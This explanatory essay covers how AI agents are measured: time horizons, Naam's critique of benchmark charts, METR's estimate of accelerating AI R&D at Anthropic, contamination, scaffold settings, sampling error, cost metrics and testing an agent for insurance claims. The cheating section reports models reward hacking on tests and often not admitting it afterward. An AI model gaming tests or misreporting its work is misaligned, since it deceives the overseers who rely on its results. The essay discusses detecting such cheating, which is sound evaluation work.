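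The evidence that agents help with technical problems is more direct. Researchers posted fewer requests for help in one of OpenAI's main support channels. Several teams that held office hours for troubleshooting saw attendance fall, and one ended its sessions to work on other improvements. OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power, and in a separate question, 40% of its staff. Nobody had to make the trade, so these answers are better evidence of researchers' enthusiasm for the agents than of the agents' value.

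People still supply most of the important ideas. According to Infobae, researchers who worked on pretraining GPT-6 Astra credited people with every key idea they named. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some of these researchers developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said his own idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the key ideas for both models.

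Some researchers said that agents lack "research taste", which fits the agents' weak results when choosing between research proposals. But one interviewee had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

### Naam's case against the benchmark charts

Google published a similar chart of success by task length with its Gemini 4 Argon model, but for only one period. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses data from Google and OpenAI to argue that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do at work. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from benchmarks give about six hours for Google and nine for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times as long.

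Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on benchmarks implied. As a rough check, the table applies METR's curve to OpenAI's published percentages for March and October, treating the two groups of tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, their midpoints on a logarithmic scale.

| Success rate | Task length, March | Task length, October | Growth |
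|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6-fold |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

The October figure of 16 minutes matches Naam's partly by luck, because he used more data and adjusted it for faulty requests and tools. The figures in the 80% row are especially uncertain because they are extrapolated from results on tasks of two hours or more to much shorter ones.

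Even so, the table suggests that Naam's conclusion about slow growth depends on the 80% success standard. At 50%, the horizon doubled about every five months, which is slower than METR's 3.6 months but still fast. Agents got much better at long tasks, but the estimated task length at which they succeed 80% of the time hardly changed.

**Unclear requests and tool errors.** Some failures have little to do with the length of a task. Lee points out that it isn't always clear at work what needs doing, and that goals can change along the way. A researcher might ask an agent to speed up "the data loader" when the project has three. If the agent picks the wrong one, it fails even if the job is short.

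If a tenth of all requests were bound to fail for such reasons, leaving them out would raise the October estimates from 16 to 26 minutes at 80% success and from 2.2 to 3 hours at 50%. If a fifth were bound to fail, even a perfect agent would succeed only 80% of the time, however short the task. Naam's 16-minute estimate already includes an allowance for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for tool errors, so these problems can explain more of the gap only if his allowance is too small. Leaving out such failures makes sense when measuring a model's ability, but researchers still lose time when they have to redo the work.

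Classifier errors can also make agents look less reliable on short tasks and more reliable on long ones. Suppose a classifier wrongly marks one success in ten as a failure and one failure in ten as a success. A true success rate of 95% on short tasks would appear as 86%, and a true rate of 20% on long tasks would appear as 26%. Agents would need a true success rate of 87.5% to reach 80% in the records, so these errors would shorten the measured 80% horizon.

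The biggest difference between the two sources may be whose time they count. METR times skilled people who are new to a project, and Naam notes that an expert in the field may be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's estimates are for researchers who know the work, its 16 minutes could equal 160 minutes on METR's scale. OpenAI's gap would then shrink from 33-fold to 3.3-fold, and Google's from 41-fold to 4.1-fold. If experts are only three times as fast, the gaps would be 11-fold and 14-fold.

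A tenfold difference in timing could explain most of the gap, though Naam is right that it can't explain all of it. OpenAI's estimates don't come from timed work, so nobody can be sure how large the difference is.

**Extrapolated horizons.** The benchmark side of the comparison is also uncertain because Naam extrapolates it, using a rule of thumb that every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index double the 80% horizon. The last model on the METR chart he shows, Claude Mythos Preview, had an 80% horizon of about four hours, which is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes and 27 times Google's nine minutes. These ratios probably understate the current gap because Mythos Preview is older than the models in the October records. The larger, extrapolated ratios depend on the rule still holding for newer models.

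**Task mix.** Researchers may keep easy jobs for themselves because explaining them would take longer than doing them, which can make agents look worse than they would on a representative sample of the company's work. Researchers may also give agents only jobs that seem safe to delegate, which can make agents look better than they would on such a sample.

Naam's figures are more useful than a benchmark to a manager who wants to know which jobs an agent can do without supervision. His ratios of 33 and 41 are much weaker evidence of how far benchmarks overstate ability, because an hour of human time may mean different things in the two sources. Agents can still be useful on longer jobs, since one that completes 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours can save a lot of work if people can quickly spot the failures.

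### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

High success rates on individual tasks don't necessarily mean that a company develops better models sooner. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) safety report found no significant acceleration of AI research from end to end. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but people were still involved.

Between 12 August and 29 October, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data and conducted about 15 interviews at the company. They estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

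METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, based partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on that index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval assumes one way of analysing the data, and other reasonable choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). When METR included models from all developers, progress was only 1.4 times as fast as before.

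The difference could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster. It could also mean that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with its competitors.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimates AI accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration, but considers this figure very uncertain. If progress is now twice as fast as before and the contributions are additive, Anthropic would still be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help. Most of that help comes from AI assisting researchers rather than agents doing research by themselves.

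Anthropic's staff reported much larger effects. In informal polls, users of its most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, partly because one person's gain is not the same as faster progress for the company. For example, if a researcher writes code for a day and then runs a three-day experiment, making the coding 12 times as fast only cuts the total from four days to just over three, a speedup of about 1.3 times.

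METR also lists reasons its main estimate could be wrong. Progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period, and the index concentrates on tasks that are easy to check. On the other hand, some growth rates have risen recently, and automating more of the research could speed up progress further. METR found no major bottleneck likely to stop progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

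Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said publishing the causes of the speedup could show others how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

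Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs, and leave open how much came from AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but a company can also hire more researchers, buy more data or run more experiments. Such inputs can also make AI more useful, because agents that write code faster help more when there is enough computing power to run the extra experiments. METR had access to data on staff numbers and computing that could help separate these causes, but too little of it is public for anyone else to repeat the analysis.

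## Errors in measurement and how to test a system well

Exams, agent tests and company records share several sources of error. A model may have seen the answers in training, or the tester may have run it with settings that limited its performance. Some successes may come from cheating, and in a small test, luck alone can put one model ahead of another.

### Contamination

Contamination usually begins when someone publishes a test, because its questions and answers then spread to the web pages, papers and code that developers train models on. Developers can filter out exact copies, but a paraphrase or a forum discussion of the solution is harder to find.

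An agent can also come across a solution during the test. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, calls this "solution contamination" when the agent uses information it wouldn't have in the situation the test imitates. For example, a programmer fixing a bug could read the project's documentation, but not the finished fix, because it wouldn't exist yet.

METR (2026) found models using remembered solutions in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. METR gave agents the contest's 12th record-setting program, from November 2024, and asked them to speed it up. Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data ran to January 2026, wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and named ideas from the 14th and 19th records. GPT-5.5 did not mention remembering any solutions, but its changes closely resembled three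 later records.

METR thinks the contamination probably made these runs much better, though it didn't measure by how much. It set them aside and started again from the 78th record, from March 2026. When METR asked the models about later records, none could identify any.

Private tests reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. Five of the nine tests in Artificial Analysis' index are private, and they make up 60% of the score. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the topic of each METR task is public, so a developer could still train a model on similar tasks, perhaps without meaning to.

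### Settings that change the score

GPT-5.6 Sol first scored 7.8% on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, which puzzled its developer because the model had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the scaffold, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action. Sol then had to work out the game again from a list of its moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest moves.

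OpenAI changed two settings so that Sol kept its reasoning between actions and summarised old material instead of deleting it, which is called compaction. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it generated a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted the change. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes him as ruling out scaffolds built for the benchmark but allowing general settings that any customer can use, provided that testers report the settings and the cost. The headline comparison is less sound because Opus 5's 30.2% appears to come from the official leaderboard, while Sol's 38.3% comes from the public games. Sol scored 7.8% on the leaderboard, and it scored higher on the public games even with the old settings.

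The effect of reasoning effort also depends on the scaffold. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six effort levels, both with its plain scaffold and with OpenAI's settings for managing memory.

| Effort | Plain scaffold | Cost | OpenAI's settings | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
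| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

With the plain scaffold, Astra scored half as much at low effort as it did with no reasoning. A tester who tried only those two levels would have concluded that reasoning hurts performance. Maximum effort was also the cheapest option in both setups, so turning the effort down would have cost more.

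Changing the scaffold doesn't always matter this much, and the only way to find out is to test more than one setup. The LessWrong post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* originally criticized METR for ignoring the companies' own coding scaffolds, but was corrected because METR had tried Claude Code and Codex and found no significant difference.

### Cheating

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched a public tracker in December 2026 that includes a test of reward hacking. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least across the test's 25 scenarios, at 0.8% of the time. The rate was 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan says it pays for these public tests itself and controls the findings, though it developed 12 of the tracker's benchmarks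 with Nvidia, whose models did badly.

Other tests give very different rates of cheating. The Center for AI Safety's CheatBench puts a tempting shortcut into each task without expressly forbidding it (Infobae, *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio*, 2026). IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports later CheatBench results. The UK's AI Security Institute ran five models 475 times each on computer-security tasks with clear rules, and The Decoder lists how often each model tried to get around the rules.

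| Test | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| CheatBench, September | 48.2% (OpenAI's Astra) | 81.5% (Grok 4.6) |
| CheatBench, later results | 11% (Claude Opus 5.5) | 78% (Grok) |
| UK AI Security Institute | 7.8% (Claude Mythos Preview) | 14.1% (GPT-5.4) |

Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of cases on one test and 11% on another, so neither figure is its rate in ordinary work. The rankings are more useful, since Grok and Gemini models were among the worst on both Gray Swan's test and CheatBench. That is a good reason to check their results with extra care. Even a low rate can matter, because agents get chances to cheat "many times a day in ordinary work", according to Gray Swan in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*.

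Testers have to decide how to score the runs in which a model cheated. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 20. Its score is 60% if cheating counts as failure and 80% if it counts as success. Leaving out the 20 tasks it cheated on gives 75%, which is fair only if the model would have solved them honestly as often as it solved the others. That is doubtful if it cheats mostly when a task is too hard.

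The estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how METR (2026) scored cheating. Under METR's usual rule that cheating is failure, the estimate was 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40. Counting the cheating runs as successes raised it above 270 hours. According to The Decoder, METR doesn't believe the model was far ahead of its rivals, so the lower figure is more believable, although it may understate what Sol could have done without cheating.

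All of this depends on testers noticing the cheating. Asking the model whether it cheated is a weak check. In the British tests, models admitted their cheating and called it wrong less than half the time (Help Net Security, *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it*, 2026). Having a separate model read the record of the run works better. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways of detecting cheating on programming tasks and found that such a judge was highly effective in clear cases, while extra hidden tests added little.

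### Sampling error

Suppose model A answers 70% of 200 questions correctly and model B answers 75%. If A and B had each answered a separate random set of 200 questions, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be

1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 200 + 0.75 × 0.25 / 200) = 0.087

or about 9 points. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 4 points in A's favour to 14 in B's, so the test doesn't separate them. It would take about 610 questions per model to bring the margin down to 5 points.

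Testers can do much better by giving both models the same questions and comparing the answers one by one. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, reveal nothing about which is better. Only the others count. If A alone is right on a questions and B alone on b, out of n in total, the margin becomes

1.96 × √(a + b − (a − b)² / n) / n

In each row below, A still scores 70% and B 75%.

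| Only A right | Only B right | Margin on the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 45 | 8.7 points |
| 10 | 20 | 5.3 points |
| 4 | 14 | 4.1 points |

The top row shows the case where the models' successes are unrelated and pairing doesn't help. In the bottom row, the models mostly succeed and fail on the same questions, so pairing shrinks the margin of error below the 5-point lead. Published scores rarely allow this calculation because they give only totals, so testers should release the results for each question.

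Paired comparisons also partly answer a complaint about METR's time horizons. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* objects that the confidence intervals are wide enough to overlap even for models of obviously different ability. A METR employee replied that most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. All the models are tested on the same tasks, so differences between them can be significant even when their intervals overlap.

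The post's other criticism, that METR has too few long tasks, is harder to answer. Opus 4.6 passed 98% of the 82 shortest tasks, so those results barely narrowed the estimate of its time horizon. Only five of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer.

Running each task several times removes some of the luck in a single run, but not the luck in which tasks the testers chose. If a model tends to pass or fail the same task every time, three runs on each of Terminal-Bench's 66 tasks (198 results) are much less informative than one run on each of 198 different tasks.

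### What the result costs

An agent that eventually succeeds may have cost more than a person would have. METR's expenditure horizon is the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement on a problem. Agents tend to do better below that budget and people above it.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, where contestants have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two since May 2024. To estimate the cost of human work, it interviewed two leading contributors about six of their records. They had spent about 140 hours, much of it on ideas that failed, to make improvements that added up to 9.8%. METR combined this with a language model's estimates for other records and settled on about 16 hours per 1% gain. At $150 an hour, that comes to $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

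Six models then worked on the 78th record for up to five days and $10,000 each, including the price of the chips. Opus 4.8 had a horizon of $3,300, the point at which its gain of about 1.3% equaled what a person would be expected to achieve for the same money. By the end it had gained about 1.5%, while $10,000 of human work would be expected to produce a 4% gain. GPT-5.5's horizon was $2,300. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seemed to be making progress, but their gains disappeared when METR reran their programs, so their horizons were zero.

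The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the ideas from the two best models, but the ideas he would have accepted accounted for only 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. He called GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data the "coolest one" and described most of the rest as fiddling with settings.

The human price is the weakest part of the calculation, so METR repeated it with two others.

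| Human cost of a 1% gain | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The horizons change greatly, and the two models swap places at the lowest price. But between the bottom two rows, the gain that Opus 4.8's horizon represents rises only from 1.3% to 1.4%. Its horizon grows because human work gets more expensive, not because the agent achieves much more. The finding that these agents made small improvements is therefore much more reliable than any of the dollar figures.

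Agents look far cheaper on tasks with a fixed end point. A post on Redwood Research's blog estimates that frontier models cost roughly 3% as much as people on tasks at their 50% time horizon. The speedrun is different because hundreds of hours of human work had already removed the easy gains, and because experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of most runs' cost. METR thinks its scaffold wasted much of that spending. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* adds that the trial left out newer models such as Fable 5 and Opus 5 and measured agents working alone, whereas researchers normally work with them.

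### Testing a system for a particular job

Suppose a travel insurer wants to know whether an agent can decide baggage claims. It should start with a random sample of its own recent claims, perhaps 200. A manager who picks them by hand will tend to remember the strange ones, much as benchmark makers often keep the tasks that models fail. The insurer's files are private, which limits contamination, but staff must remove the original decision and any later letters from each file to avoid the solution contamination that CAISI describes.

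Before anyone runs the agent, the insurer should write down what counts as a pass. A pass might require the right payment and a correct reason. The insurer might also give zero to any decision that reveals another customer's details, as Artificial Analysis does for prohibited actions in office workflows. If the insurer sets the standard after seeing the results, it will be tempted to excuse the agent's mistakes.

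Two experienced assessors should then decide every claim separately, and the insurer should record how long they take. If they agree with each other on only 85% of claims, an agent that agrees with one of them on 85% may be doing as well as a person. Paying people to do short tasks isn't expensive. ARC Prize paid its human players $115 for a 90-minute session, which came to about $13 per game attempted, plus a $5 bonus for each game they finished.

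The agent should run with the tools, settings and model version it would have in the job, as the ARC-AGI-3 case shows. Artificial Analysis repeats its tests one to five times. Three runs per claim would be reasonable here, since they would reveal claims on which the agent reaches different decisions in different runs. The insurer can use the same runs to vary the wording of the request and the order of the documents. METR believes the wording of prompts and instructions can also change how often a model cheats.

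CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* urges testers to search actively for cheating by examining successful runs, which people seldom question. A reviewer who read 50 of these runs at random would have an 87% chance of seeing at least one cheat if 4% were cheats, but only a 33% chance if 0.8% were. The British institute therefore has a language model screen the runs and people review them. CAISI had people confirm every case of successful cheating it reported, but warns that its tool may have missed some.

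The final report should give the cost per claim, including the time people spend checking, and the results for each type of claim. An agent that gets 96% of 180 ordinary claims and 55% of 20 theft claims right averages 92%, which would hide the problem from anyone who read only the overall figure. The contrast was even bigger in CheatBench, where Fable 5.1 cheated in 5% of certain game tasks and 100% of the knowledge-work tasks, according to Infobae.

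The category with the lowest score may have done badly partly by chance, especially if there are many small categories. If an insurer's AI agent gets 11 of 20 theft claims right, for example, its true accuracy on theft claims could be anywhere from about 34% to 74%. The insurer should test the agent on a new batch of theft claims before deciding to keep it away from them.

### Expense and delay

If each claim takes half an hour, two assessors would need 200 hours between them for the whole sample, which would cost $8,000 at $40 an hour. Most insurers can afford that, but the cost rises quickly as tasks get longer. Having three people attempt each of 40 tasks, at 30 hours per attempt, would take 3,600 hours and cost $540,000 at $150 an hour. According to one reply to *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, METR's incomplete set of human times took several researcher-years, and the difficulty will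 probably grow exponentially as tasks get longer.

Delay is the more serious objection, because a developer may have already replaced a model by the time a careful test of it is finished. The METR employee writes that models seem to have partly mastered MirrorCode while its makers were still building it. Delay is less of a problem for a company testing for its own use, which can reuse the claims, the pass mark and the human decisions, and pay only for new runs and reviews when a new model comes out.

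The insurer can also begin with a much smaller test. If an agent fails 12 of 30 claims, the insurer knows within a day or two that it can't leave the agent unsupervised. Passing all 30 would prove less, since an agent that fails 10% of claims would still do so about once in 24 tries. An insurer with thousands of claims a month would need the larger test before it stopped checking the agent's decisions.
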